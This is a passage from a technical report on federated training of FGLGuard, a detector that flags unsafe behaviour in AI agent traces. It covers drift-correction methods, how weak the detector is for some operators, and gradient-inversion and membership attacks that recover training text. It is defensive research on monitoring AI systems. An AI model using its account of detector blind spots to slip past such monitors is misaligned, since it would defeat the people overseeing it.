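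The extra steps make the average less sensitive to how steep each loss is. After a single step, the operator with the steeper loss has moved further, and the average reflects this. After ten steps, both operators are close to their own best values, and the average mostly reflects where those values are. With unlimited local training the result would be 0.5, halfway between them. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) named this effect client drift in *SCAFFOLD* ("client" is the usual technical word for a participant). Pathak and Wainwright (2020) proved in *FedSplit* that even with exact gradients and every participant present, several local steps per round generally lead to the wrong value.

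Smaller steps reduce the error but slow the training. According to *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (Malekmohammadi, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2021), the final error for losses of this shape depends almost entirely on the step size multiplied by one less than the number of local steps. With ten steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1, w settles at about 0.86. The rule was too crude for the neural network tested in the paper, so the operators would have to find good settings by experiment.

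Drift disappears if one value of w is best for every operator. Pathak and Wainwright consider this unrealistic and say that if it were true, there would be little reason to federate. Malekmohammadi and colleagues disagree, because a large neural network can often fit every participant's training data at once, and federating still selects a model that works for all of them. Their argument is plausible for operators that face different attacks or use different tools, but it fails when operators' labels conflict.

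### Penalties and corrections

FGLGuard takes its distance penalty from FedProx. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, set it at μ/2 times the squared distance from the coordinator's parameters, so a larger μ holds the operators closer together. In the two-operator example, if both operators train until their penalised losses stop falling, the penalty has these effects:

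| μ | Where w settles | Rounds needed to cut the remaining distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 49 |

A heavier penalty gives a better answer more slowly, and no fixed penalty gives exactly 0.9. For bowl-shaped losses, Malekmohammadi and colleagues show that FedProx reaches the right answer if the penalty grows at a suitable rate during training. The operators also have to tune the penalty's weight, μ. Li and colleagues tried four values on each of five datasets, and the best value ranged from 0.001 to 1 depending on the dataset.

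FedProx's best-known result is an average gain of 22 percentage points in accuracy over federated averaging, in simulations where 90% of the selected devices failed to finish their local training. Federated averaging discarded the unfinished work, while FedProx used it, so we can learn little from the result about the effect of the penalty alone. Organisations with reliable servers would have few such failures and should expect a much smaller gain.

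SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step instead of limiting the distance. Each participant keeps an estimate, cᵢ, of its own gradient, and the coordinator keeps the average of these estimates, c. A local step then becomes

w ← w − (step size) × (local gradient − cᵢ + c)

At the joint optimum of 0.9, the two operators' gradients are 0.9 and −0.9, which average to 0. Subtracting 0.9 from the first operator's gradient gives w − 0.9, and adding 0.9 to the second's gives 9(w − 0.9). Both corrected gradients are zero at 0.9, so extra local steps do no harm. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) defines the ideal correction this way. No operator knows its ideal correction in advance, so each estimates it from its latest local steps and improves the estimate from round to round. In the example, this method reaches 0.9 even with ten local steps.

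SCAFFOLD's corrections are as large as the model, so they double the traffic, which would raise FGLGuard's from 160 MB to 320 MB per operator. Participants must also store their corrections between rounds and take part often enough to keep them current. *FedOAED* (2025) reports that in simulations with few participants per round, SCAFFOLD stalled near 20% accuracy on Shakespeare's text, while FedProx reached about 45%. A handful of operators that are always online would not have this problem.

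Another remedy needs no stored corrections. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) proposes training twice with different settings and combining the results so that most of the error cancels. In the two-operator example, ten steps of 0.01 lead to 0.865 and ten steps of 0.02 lead to 0.825. Doubling the first result and subtracting the second gives 0.904. This method requires a second complete training run.

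### Comparisons on real data

Karimireddy and colleagues divided images of handwritten characters among 100 participants, sorted so that each participant had only a few kinds of character. Federated averaging needed 258 rounds to reach 50% accuracy with one pass over the local data per round, 711 with ten passes, and more than 1,000 with twenty. SCAFFOLD needed 77, 286 and 266 rounds in the same three settings. When a random sample made up a tenth of each participant's data, federated averaging with twenty passes needed 18 rounds. Operators might get some of this benefit by adding the same public benchmark traces to their own, though public traces would resemble their private ones less closely than the random sample resembled the participants' data.

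Recent comparisons have reached different conclusions about which method is best. In *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026) compared seven methods for predicting deaths in hospital, across 12 care units of one hospital and, separately, across 49 hospitals. They tuned all seven by the same rule and repeated each comparison ten times. SCAFFOLD came first in both federations, but never by more than 0.008 in AUROC. In *Understanding Trajectory Heterogeneity in Federated World Model Learning* (2026), SCAFFOLD did worse than federated averaging in all 32 settings and raised the prediction error by 22% on average, while FedProx lowered it by 0.6%. *Med-MMFL* (2026) found no consistent winner among six methods on medical data, though FedProx was best in 7 of 16 settings and did particularly well when participants' data differed.

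Local training settings may explain part of the disagreement. Tertulino and colleagues found that SCAFFOLD works well with plain gradient descent and a carefully tuned step size, so a comparison that uses other settings could understate how well it performs. FedProx looks like the safer default because it seldom does much harm, but its benefit is usually small.

How researchers run and evaluate the training can matter more than the choice of method. In the care-unit federation, testing the model from the last round instead of the best one changed AUROC by up to 0.084. Adding artificial examples of the rare outcome to each participant's data lowered AUROC by up to 0.074. At their largest, these effects were about ten times SCAFFOLD's lead.

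Detecting network attacks is closer to monitoring agents. *EdgeDetect* (2026) classified network traffic as normal or as one of six kinds of attack. Accuracy fell from 98.0% when participants' data was evenly mixed to 94.2% when it was very uneven, so the error rate nearly tripled, from 2.0% to 5.8%. The attacks in such datasets are much easier to recognise than the misbehaviour in FGLGuard's benchmarks, where accuracy is lower to begin with.

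### When some operators have no unsafe traces

Yu and colleagues tested FGLGuard on traces sorted by label. In the most extreme version, two of the four operators had only safe traces and two had only unsafe ones. The last column below is an estimate that assumes the scores of safe and unsafe traces follow bell curves of equal width.

| Training method | AUROC | Unsafe traces caught when 10% of safe ones raise an alarm |
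|---|---|---|
| Each operator alone | 0.509 | 11% |
| Plain federated averaging | 0.522 | 11% |
| FGLGuard, with the proximal penalty | 0.578 | 16% |
| Pooled traces | about 0.70 | 29% |

The first three detectors are too weak to use in practice. Flagging the same number of traces at random would catch 10% of the unsafe ones, so the penalty's improvement in AUROC from 0.522 to 0.578 is only of scientific interest. Even the pooled detector would miss about seven in ten unsafe traces. By the same estimate, a detector would need an AUROC of about 0.9 to catch 70% of them.

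Local training fails here because an operator that has only safe traces can reduce its loss by scoring everything as safe, without learning anything about misbehaviour. The other two operators learn to score everything as unsafe, and averaging these detectors does not produce one that can distinguish safe traces from unsafe ones. Exchanging gradients after every step would avoid this, but it takes many more rounds, and Kale notes that these also use up privacy budget.

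Few real operators would have only unsafe traces, but many might have no known unsafe ones. Milder sorting of traces between operators lowered scores less. With eight operators, each receiving mostly one kind of trace, plain averaging scored 0.646 and FGLGuard 0.667. These scores are still too low for a detector people would rely on. SCAFFOLD's results were erratic and fell to 0.540 in one of the milder tests. Yu and colleagues list Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, among their training settings. If they also used it for SCAFFOLD, it could have contributed to the erratic results.

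Giving unsafe traces more weight in training to make up for their scarcity can make detection much worse. Yu and colleagues tried this with 5% unsafe traces and fairly strong sorting, and gave each unsafe trace 19 times the normal weight. With false alarms limited to 10% of safe traces, the share of unsafe traces caught fell from 22.1% to 0.9%. At those rates, an operator with 500 unsafe runs among 10,000 would catch four or five instead of about 110, with up to 950 false alarms either way.

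### Weighting domains equally

Weighting operators by their number of traces lets a large group of similar operators dominate the detector. FGLGuard instead gives each domain, or type of work, the same total weight and divides it among the domain's operators by number of traces. If two bookkeeping operators have 600 and 300 traces and a law office has 100, this raises the law office's influence from 10% to 50%.

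Each of the law office's traces, including any that are mislabelled, then counts nine times as much as a bookkeeping trace. The federation also has to agree on what the domains are. Yu and colleagues prove that an operator cannot gain influence by splitting itself in two within a domain, but under their rule it would gain influence if it persuaded the others to recognise a new domain for it.

Yu and colleagues tested the rule with eight simulated operators, two in each of four domains. Three of the domains were FGLGuard's benchmarks. The fourth was a set of artificial attacks on tools, and both the domain-weighted and the pooled detector scored 0.998 on it.

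| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, weighted by size | 0.704 | 0.713 | 0.519 |
| Federated, weighted by domain | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.589 |
| Pooled traces from all four domains | 0.662 | 0.798 | 0.619 |

Equal weighting lowers the score on the largest domain, Agent-SafetyBench, by 0.031 and raises the scores on the two smaller ones. But AgentDojo's score only rises from chance to 0.589, which is still too low to be useful, and its test set is too small to measure the gain precisely. Only the R-Judge score, about 0.8, is high enough that the detector might help a human reviewer choose which traces to read.

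The cause of the differences is also unclear from the description of this experiment. Yu and colleagues define an operator's size as its number of graph nodes and say that every domain contributed exactly 1,000 nodes, which would make the two weightings identical. If size meant the number of traces, R-Judge's weight would rise from 25% to 30% under size weighting, yet its score fell by 0.084. The general argument for protecting small domains is sound, but these figures are weak evidence of how much the rule helps.

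They also don't show that an operator gains by joining others that do different work. Yu and colleagues compare the federated detector with detectors trained only on other domains, which averaged between 0.537 and 0.573, but an operator would want to compare it with a detector trained on its own traces. The closest figures come from the earlier test with four similar operators. Their own detectors scored only 0.007, 0.035 and 0.005 lower than the domain-weighted one on the three benchmarks. The amounts of data differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that traces from unrelated work add little.

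### Keeping some layers local

Operators with conflicting labelling standards can share part of a detector and keep the rest local. A neural network processes a trace in layers. In FedPer, each participant trains all the layers but sends only the early ones to the coordinator. The accounting firm and the law office could then jointly learn how to represent a login after a refusal, while each keeps its own final layer for classifying that behaviour as safe or unsafe. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021), a survey, also describes the reverse arrangement, with local early layers and shared final ones. This might suit operators whose languages or models differ but who agree on what is unsafe.

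Each operator's local layers learn only from that operator's labels, so an operator with no unsafe traces cannot train a useful final layer, and a new member starts without one. The survey reports much higher accuracy for FedPer than for federated averaging on very uneven data, but *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.518 for FedPer, against 0.627 for the paper's own method. Yu and colleagues did not test local layers, so nobody knows whether they would help FGLGuard.

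Personalisation also makes a federation harder to check, because there may be no common detector to test. *Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (2025) had to leave one personalised method out of its fairness comparison for this reason. Kale adds that keeping layers local changes what the updates can leak and would require every training task to specify which parameters participants share.

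### Different models and different teams

An operator can change its agents' underlying model at any time. Yu and colleagues repeated their experiments with the smaller open model Qwen3-8B in place of OpenAI's gpt-5-nano. On Agent-SafetyBench, FGLGuard's AUROC fell from 0.726 to 0.637 and the pooled baseline's from 0.695 to 0.580. On a collection with attackers planted among the agents, FGLGuard's AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.731. Yu and colleagues attribute the drops to the smaller model's shorter and noisier messages. FGLGuard still scored higher than the other detectors, but its AUROC on Agent-SafetyBench is too low to rely on.

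A real change of model could be worse than in this test, where every operator changed at once and the researchers retrained the detectors on the new model's traces. They tried neither an old detector on a new model nor a federation whose members use different models. An operator that switches models should therefore retest the detector before trusting its alarms.

They did test what happens when the communication pattern within a team changes. Detectors trained on randomly connected teams scored between 0.804 and 0.849 on teams arranged as a chain, a tree or a star. Detectors trained on those arrangements scored only 0.559 to 0.596 on randomly connected teams. These are single runs, but they suggest that a detector trained on uniform teams may fail on other kinds of team, and that a federation should recruit operators with varied teams.

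### How one score can hide a failing operator

A coordinator will probably judge the detector by its results on all operators' test traces together. Suppose the accounting firm has 600 test traces, the travel agency has 300 and the law office has 100, and a tenth of the traces are unsafe.

| Operator | Unsafe traces caught | Safe traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | 57 of 60 | 30 of 540 |
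| Travel agency | 28 of 30 | 15 of 270 |
| Law office | 2 of 10 | 45 of 90 |
| All three | 87 of 100 | 90 of 900 |

Overall, the detector catches 87% of unsafe traces and meets FGLGuard's 10% limit on false alarms. These figures, in the bottom row, don't show that at the law office it misses eight in ten unsafe traces and flags half of the safe ones.

A combined AUROC can mislead even when the operators are equally large. Suppose two operators have 1,000 traces each, with 200 unsafe traces at the first and 10 at the second. A detector that gives every trace from the first operator the same high score and every trace from the second the same low score has an AUROC of 0.75, even though it cannot tell safe traces from unsafe ones at either operator. Differences this large occurred in the care units studied by Tertulino and colleagues, where mortality ranged from 0.3% to 20.3% and one unit held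 78.7% of the records.

Studies of network attacks show similar problems with rare attacks. *Federated Learning in the Wild* (2025) tested ten shared models on each of 15 participants' data. For two kinds of attack, all but one of the training methods scored below 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The paper suggests that these attacks were scarce in the training data and that weighting by size favoured participants with more data.

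The simplest remedy is to report the results for each operator, including the worst. Some researchers measure fairness by how little the scores vary between operators, which would rate a detector that is equally bad for everyone as perfectly fair. *FAIRVAR* (2025) avoids this by comparing only models whose average loss is close to the best achievable. Training can also give more weight to the operators for whom the model performs worst. According to *ATR-Bench* (2025), such methods can lower overall performance and often assume that participants report their losses honestly. Defences against dishonest participants can counteract this weighting. *OmniMed-FL* (2026) warns that a rule that discounts unusual updates may also discard a genuine minority signal.

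Small operators are also the hardest to evaluate. Catching two of ten unsafe traces is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 6% to 51%. False alarms are easier to control because safe traces are plentiful. If the law office used its 90 safe traces to set its own threshold, it could reduce its false alarms from 45 to nine, though it might then catch even fewer unsafe traces.

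## What shared updates reveal

The accounting firm computes its updates from its traces, and someone who sees the updates it sends to the coordinator can sometimes reconstruct the traces from them. This attack is called gradient inversion. It uses only information that the firm shares as part of the training protocol, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the firm's systems.

### How a gradient contains its input

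Take the simplest possible detector. It multiplies three features of a trace by three weights, adds a number called the bias, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The features are the number of refused requests, the number of approvals by a human and the number of logins with somebody else's credential. One trace has the features x = (2, 0, 1). Its label is 1, for unsafe, and the detector gives it a score of 0.6, so the error (score minus label) is −0.4. With the usual loss, the gradient for each weight is the error times the feature, and the gradient for the bias is the error itself:

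weights: −0.4 × (2, 0, 1) = (−0.8, 0, −0.4)

bias: −0.4

Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient and get (2, 0, 1), the exact features of the trace. The sign of the bias gradient also reveals the label, because the error is negative only for unsafe traces.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same division works on the first layer of many neural networks. Each unit in such a layer has its own weights and bias, and the division recovers the input from any unit that the input activates. The error here is the signal that the later layers pass back to that unit.

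Batches make this harder. Suppose the firm computes one gradient on two traces, the second being a safe trace with features (0, 3, 1) and an error of +0.3. The weight gradients add up to (−0.8, 0.9, −0.1) and the bias gradients to −0.1, so the division gives (8, −9, 1), which can't be a real trace because the number of approvals is negative. The result is four times the first trace minus three times the second, and the attacker can't separate them from this alone. However, a layer with hundreds of units gives the attacker hundreds of different mixtures, and a unit that only one trace activates still reveals that trace exactly. Much of the research on gradient inversion is about separating such mixtures.

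Running several local steps also complicates the attack, because the firm sends only the total change. If the firm trained on a single trace with plain gradient descent, the division would still work, since every step changes the weights by a multiple of the same x. With many traces, each step mixes them differently and starts from parameters the attacker never sees.

The optimiser also affects what the attacker can learn. Adam, which FGLGuard uses, rescales each parameter's step according to that parameter's past gradients. Its first step moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, so the division would give (1, 0, 1) instead of (2, 0, 1). The attacker would learn which features were present but not how often. After more steps, different sequences of gradients can produce the same total change, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Efficiency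 to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*.

### From embeddings back to text

Text embeddings, such as the lists of numbers that FGLGuard's detector reads, are meaningless to a human reader but not anonymous. Yu and colleagues cite *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) for the finding that sentence embeddings can be turned back into nearly verbatim text. Because "sharing them is sharing the trace", as Yu and colleagues write, FGLGuard's operators do not exchange embeddings.

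The same argument applies to an embedding that an attacker extracts from an update. FGLGuard averages over three rounds of messages, which should make the wording harder to recover. But if an agent sent only one message in those rounds, the average depends on that message alone.

### From images to sentences, 2019 to 2024

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) traces the attacks back to *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019). In the 2019 paper, the attacker starts with random data, computes the gradient it would produce, and keeps adjusting the data until this gradient matches the observed one. The method suits images, because a pixel can be made slightly darker, but it works poorly on text, where there is nothing halfway between "refused" and "approved".

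LAMP, a 2022 attack that reconstructs text from gradients, alternates between adjusting its guess numerically and reordering the words, and uses a language model to favour plausible sentences. It works poorly on batches. Li and Li tested it on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using gradients that each combined four short sentences from film reviews. LAMP scored 12.9 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original text appears in the reconstruction in the right order.

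DAGER, from 2024, scored 100 on the same test. It uses geometry instead of trial and error. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's hidden dimension. If the hidden dimension is three and the text has two tokens, the two lists define a plane in three-dimensional space, and the gradient of a linear layer reveals this plane. The attacker can check every token in the vocabulary and keep only those that lie in the plane, since few other tokens lie there by chance.

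If the text has three unrelated tokens, they span the whole space, every token in the vocabulary passes the test, and the attacker learns nothing. DAGER therefore fails once the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension, which is 768 in some small models and 4,096 in GPT-J. The average agent run in the collection by Kapoor and colleagues has about 28 times as many tokens as GPT-J's limit, counting repeated text. In 2024 it was reasonable to think long traces were safe from this kind of attack.

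### What changed in 2026

SOMP, Li and Li's method, handles mixtures of long texts much better than DAGER. It generates many candidate sentences and searches for the small set whose gradients add up to the observed gradient. With 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each, SOMP scored 76.4 on GPT-J, compared with 31.6 for DAGER, and it still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) removed another weakness of DAGER, whose pass-or-fail test can reject the correct token because of small rounding errors. TIGER instead measures how far a candidate lies from the plane and gradually reduces the distance, using up to 15 layers of the model. When participants stored their gradients with 16 bits per number instead of 32, DAGER recovered nothing, while TIGER's word overlap with the original text fell only from 99.1% to 94.5%. TIGER also worked on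 a text-embedding model, with a word overlap of about 60% for batches of 16 short texts. That would matter to a federation that trains its text encoder along with its detector, though FGLGuard keeps its encoder fixed.

Images and tables of numbers are at least as exposed. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from one gradient. They only observed the network, which was trained honestly.

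A malicious coordinator can do more, because it chooses the parameters that participants train. Diana and colleagues use this power to confirm that recovered numerical records are correct. A person can usually tell whether a recovered sentence makes sense, but not whether a row of numbers is right. In the example above, (8, −9, 1) was obviously wrong, but (3, 1, 1) would have looked like a real trace. In their attack, the coordinator sets the first layer so that its units divide the possible inputs into slices. An algebraic test then shows when a slice contains only one record, which the attacker then knows it has recovered exactly. The attack assumes that each participant sends one gradient per round, computed on all its data.

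Shi and colleagues go further with a privacy backdoor, a change to the model that makes ordinary training store participants' examples in it. The coordinator supplies an adapter in which certain units each respond to at most one training example. Each of these units changes at most once, so large batches and Adam's averaging of past gradients don't mix its stored example with others. The adapter's effects on the model's output cancel out, so participants see no loss of quality. In tests on four language models and four datasets, the coordinator reconstructed 59% to 79% of the training examples from only the sum of the participants' updates.

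The attack requires the coordinator to control the adapter's design and have some public data resembling the target's. Operators could make the attack harder by insisting on a standard adapter and generating its starting values themselves, but they would still have to accept new values from the coordinator after every round. Standard adapters are also vulnerable. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) recovers text and images from the gradients of low-rank adapters when the coordinator has tampered with both the underlying model and the adapter.

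### A participant who steals from the others

All the attackers so far have been coordinators or people who can read what the coordinator receives. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) showed in November that an ordinary participant can also recover other participants' text.

Every participant receives the shared model before and after each round. The difference between the two, divided by the learning rate, is the average gradient. A participant that knows how many others took part can work out the total and subtract its own gradient. For example, if four participants' gradients for one parameter average 5, they add up to 20. A participant whose own gradient was 2 then knows that the other three add up to 18 and average 6. If there are only two participants, each can calculate the other's exact gradient.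 The others can't detect this attack because the attacker follows every rule.

The remainder is a mixture of the gradients from everyone else's text. Some language models have separate tables for input and output tokens. In those models, the gradient for the input table is nonzero only for tokens that occurred in the text, so the attacker can list them. In one test, the list contained 866 of the 921 tokens and no wrong ones. The attacker builds candidate sentences from the list and checks each by computing the gradient it would have produced. If a sentence was in the training data, its gradient should be present in the mixture at the same strength for several of its tokens. The attacker then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find, and repeats the search.

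The main experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model with a hidden dimension of 768. Four participants each contributed 32 sentences from film reviews, cut to at most 16 tokens, for up to 2,048 tokens in total. The first search recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more rounds of subtraction and searching brought the total to 100. Across all models and datasets, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from mixtures with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. From a mixture of 128 sentences from Enron employees' emails, they recovered a street address, phone numbers and the name of somebody's doctor.

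The attack also takes little compute, needing between 11 and 19 minutes on one graphics processor for a mixture of 64 sentences. DAGER and SOMP recovered no sentence exactly in any of the tests, but exact recovery requires every token to be correct, and DAGER cannot recover the last token of a sentence when a model trains by predicting the next token. Measures that give credit for partial recovery are a fairer basis for comparison, and the new method also did better on those in almost all settings.

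The results depend on several conditions, some of which real federations would rarely meet.

| Condition | Result when it held | Result when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Each block of the model runs its two main parts side by side, as in Pythia and GPT-J | 100 of 128 sentences on Pythia | 38 of 2,208 on GPT-2, 7 of 32 on Mistral 7B, with a reduced version of the attack |
| The coordinator applies the average gradient directly | 100 of 128, or 101 with weighting by size | None when the coordinator used Adam to apply the average |
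| The texts are short | All 32 emails, at up to 48 tokens each | Far fewer at 96 tokens, and a third of the accepted sentences were wrong |
| The mixture is small | 78% of 128 sentences | About 42% of 512 sentences, and almost none in the largest mixtures |
| Participants train all the model's parameters | All of the results above | Not tested with adapters |

Shrikanth and colleagues caution that the current attack's failure against Adam does not prove that Adam protects anyone. Clipping the gradients, a common way to limit any one participant's influence, made no difference to the attack. Adding noise stopped it at every noise level they tried.

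Local training also made no difference across 20 combinations of step counts and learning rates. This is surprising because the derivation assumes that every participant computes one gradient from the shared parameters. The local steps may have been too small to move the parameters much, so that the sum of the steps still looked like a single gradient. Hours of local training on thousands of traces would be a much harder test.

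For organisations, the fact that the attacker is a participant matters more than the percentages. Operators might check a coordinator carefully and bind it by contract, yet admit dozens of other members, some of them competitors. Cryptography that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates does not stop this attack, because the attacking participant uses only that sum.

### How far the attacks reach in practice

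Most attacks succeed under conditions that favour the attacker. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), which studies image models, acknowledges that this is true of its own experiments. Most of them use one example, one local step, known labels and deliberately vulnerable targets, so they show worst-case rather than typical leakage. *AEGIS* (2026) states that the attacks LAMP, DAGER and SOMP all assume that a participant shares the gradient from one small batch after one step, unlike in federated averaging. SOMP still recovered substantial information in further tests with several local passes, so local training weakens the attacks but does not reliably stop them.

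Adapters also help, because their much smaller updates contain less information. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains that several inputs can then produce the same gradient, so the attacker cannot tell which was real. It also proposes an attack on image models that uses a generative model to narrow down the possibilities. Some earlier attacks on adapters worked only if the training text had fewer tokens than the adapter's rank, which is often 16 or 32. Sami and colleagues avoid that restriction, but their attack requires the coordinator to tamper with the model.

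Participants can also change the text before training on it. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) replace each token with one that has a different meaning but a similar representation inside the model. They choose replacements that keep the model's internal values close to those for the original text. An attacker who inverts the gradient perfectly then recovers the wrong words. The strongest attacks in their tests recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens. Models trained on the altered text performed about as well as those trained on the original, with F1 scores of up to 0.92.

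Those tests came before SOMP, TIGER and the November attack. They also didn't involve agent traces, in which a single word can decide the label. If "denied" and "granted" have similar representations, swapping one for the other could make a break-in look like an authorised login. An operator would need to check that its detector still works after training on altered traces.

On this evidence, a curious coordinator or participant would probably recover little text from an adapter that a large operator had trained for hours. A malicious coordinator is a much greater danger, particularly if it also supplies the model. Operators should also consider how long others will store their updates, because anyone who keeps them can try newer attacks on them. DAGER's limit looked like a barrier in 2024, but newer attacks had overcome it by late 2026.

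### Learning about the data without reading it

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, or a good guess at one, wants to know only whether it was in the training data. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the model tends to be more confident about them than about similar examples it has never seen. If the detector scores a trace at 0.98 and slightly altered copies of it at 0.80, the original was probably in the training data. The signal is usually weaker when the training data are plentiful and varied.

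Proof that a record was used in training can be damaging in itself. Suppose a former employee of the accounting firm has a copy of the trace in which the agent used an administrator's password. Proving that the firm trained on this trace with the label "unsafe" would also prove that it knew about the incident. The checking step in the November attack is a form of membership inference, since it tests whether a given sentence contributed to the mixture. The attack's word list can also reveal information about people. If it contains all the fragments of a rare surname such as Lindqvist, someone with that name may well appear in somebody's traces, even if the attacker never recovers a full sentence.

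Property inference targets facts about a participant's data as a whole, such as the languages its agents use or how often they misbehave. Simple arithmetic is enough to infer some properties. Suppose an untrained detector gives every trace a score of 0.5, and an operator computes one gradient on 1,000 traces, of which 200 are unsafe. The gradient for the detector's final bias is the average score minus the share of unsafe traces, or 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A coordinator that sees this gradient can conclude that 20% of the operator's traces are unsafe, a rate the company might want to hide from its competitors. Local training with Adam would make this estimate less precise.

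The survey *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) cites a membership attack in which the attacker only observes, and a property attack in which the attacker also inserts doctored data.

### Leakage from the finished model

Every operator would receive the finished detector even if nobody could see the updates. Generative language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted thousands of training examples from commercial models by prompting them. They consider this a poor way to attack federated fine-tuning, because the attacker can't choose which examples come out and the fine-tuning data are a tiny part of all the data the model was trained on.

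A detector that returns only a score cannot repeat its training text. But if the operators build their detector by fine-tuning a language model, each of them holds its parameters and might be able to make it generate text again. Membership inference works on either kind of detector. An operator that leaves the federation keeps its copy of the detector and can continue testing it. The departed operator's traces also continue to influence the shared detector unless the remaining operators retrain it without those traces.

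### What FGLGuard's operators give away

Yu and colleagues describe FGLGuard as privacy-preserving because raw traces never leave the operators. They report no attempt to reconstruct traces from the updates and no test for membership or property inference. Their experiments also don't use secure aggregation or differential privacy. The privacy claim therefore rests on the operators keeping their raw traces. The data they send falls into three groups.

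| What each operator sends | What the coordinator can read directly | What an attack might add |
|---|---|---|
| Its parameters, in each of 40 rounds | Nothing about individual traces | Embeddings of messages, or whether a known trace was used |
| The number of agents in its training graphs | Roughly how much data it has | Little |
| A score and a label for each trace it set aside to choose the threshold | How many of these traces are unsafe | Whether a known trace is among them |

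The parameters are the hardest to exploit. On Agent-SafetyBench, each operator trained on 340 traces from teams of four agents, so its update mixes 1,360 agent descriptions of 384 numbers each. That is well past the point where DAGER's test stops working. Two training passes with Adam make the individual descriptions even harder to recover. The simple division can't be used either, because the published formula for FGLGuard's first layer has no bias.

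Graph networks are not safe in general, though. *GRAIN* (Drencheva, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) attacked graph attention networks, the type FGLGuard uses, and reconstructed up to 80% of graphs exactly, including their connections and features. The attack assumed a single gradient and features with a limited set of possible values, such as the types of atom in a molecule. FGLGuard's embeddings can take any value, but they come from text, and agents' messages are often formulaic. An attacker could run likely messages through the same public encoder and test the resulting embeddings. Whether this would work after two passes of local training is unknown. Testing it would take fairly little compute, since FGLGuard trains quickly.

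The coordinator can learn about an operator directly from the scores and labels it shares. On Agent-SafetyBench, each operator set aside 40 traces to choose the threshold. The coordinator can count the labels to learn how many of the 40 are unsafe. If the traces are a random sample, the unsafe share is a good estimate of the operator's incident rate.

The scores also allow a much more precise membership test than the detector's confidence does. The coordinator has the finished detector, so if it obtains a copy of a trace, it can compute the trace's score and look for the same number in the operator's list. If scores have six decimal places and are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, an unrelated trace has about a one in 25,000 chance of matching one of 40 entries.

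Most of this exposure is unnecessary. To choose the threshold, the coordinator needs only the total counts, across all operators, of safe traces and of unsafe traces that score above each candidate value. Operators could send their own counts for thresholds 0.01 apart, which FGLGuard already includes among its candidates. The exact scores would then stay private, and a match to the nearest hundredth would prove little. The counts would still reveal how many unsafe traces each operator has, unless the coordinator could see only the totals across operators.

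## Secure aggregation and secure hardware

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a coordinator learn the sum of the participants' contributions but not any individual contribution. FGLGuard's operators could use it to choose a threshold from their combined counts without disclosing their individual incident rates. They could hide their updates the same way, because federated averaging needs only their weighted sum.

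A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers similar protection through hardware. The coordinator computes the sum in an isolated part of a processor, and outsiders can verify which program is running there.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose the accounting firm has 5 unsafe traces, the travel agency has 7 and the law office has 9. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol in which each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One partner adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. Here the firm and the agency agree on 30, the firm and the law office on 45, and the agency and the law office on 80. All sums are modulo 100, which means that only the remainder after division by 100 is kept.

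| Operator | Count | Masks | What the coordinator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | 5 | +30, +45 | 80 |
| Travel agency | 7 | −30, +80 | 57 |
| Law office | 9 | −45, −80 | 84 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The 80 reveals nothing about the firm's count. Each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so any count could have produced the 80. The modulus must be larger than the largest possible total, or the total would wrap around too.

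To protect an update, the operators round its parameters to whole numbers and mask each one separately. For FGLGuard, every pair of operators would need half a million masks, which they can generate without sending them to each other. Each operator publishes one key and keeps a matching private key. Each partner in a pair computes the same secret from its own private key and the other's public key, then uses a random-number generator to expand the secret into the masks they need. The coordinator passes on the public keys but cannot compute the secret from them.

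Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that secure aggregation among 1,024 participants, each sending about a million 16-bit numbers, takes 1.73 times as much traffic as sending the data unprotected. Most of the increase comes from the larger modulus, since a sum of 1,024 such numbers needs 26 bits. With four operators, the sum would need only 18 bits.

### When a participant drops out

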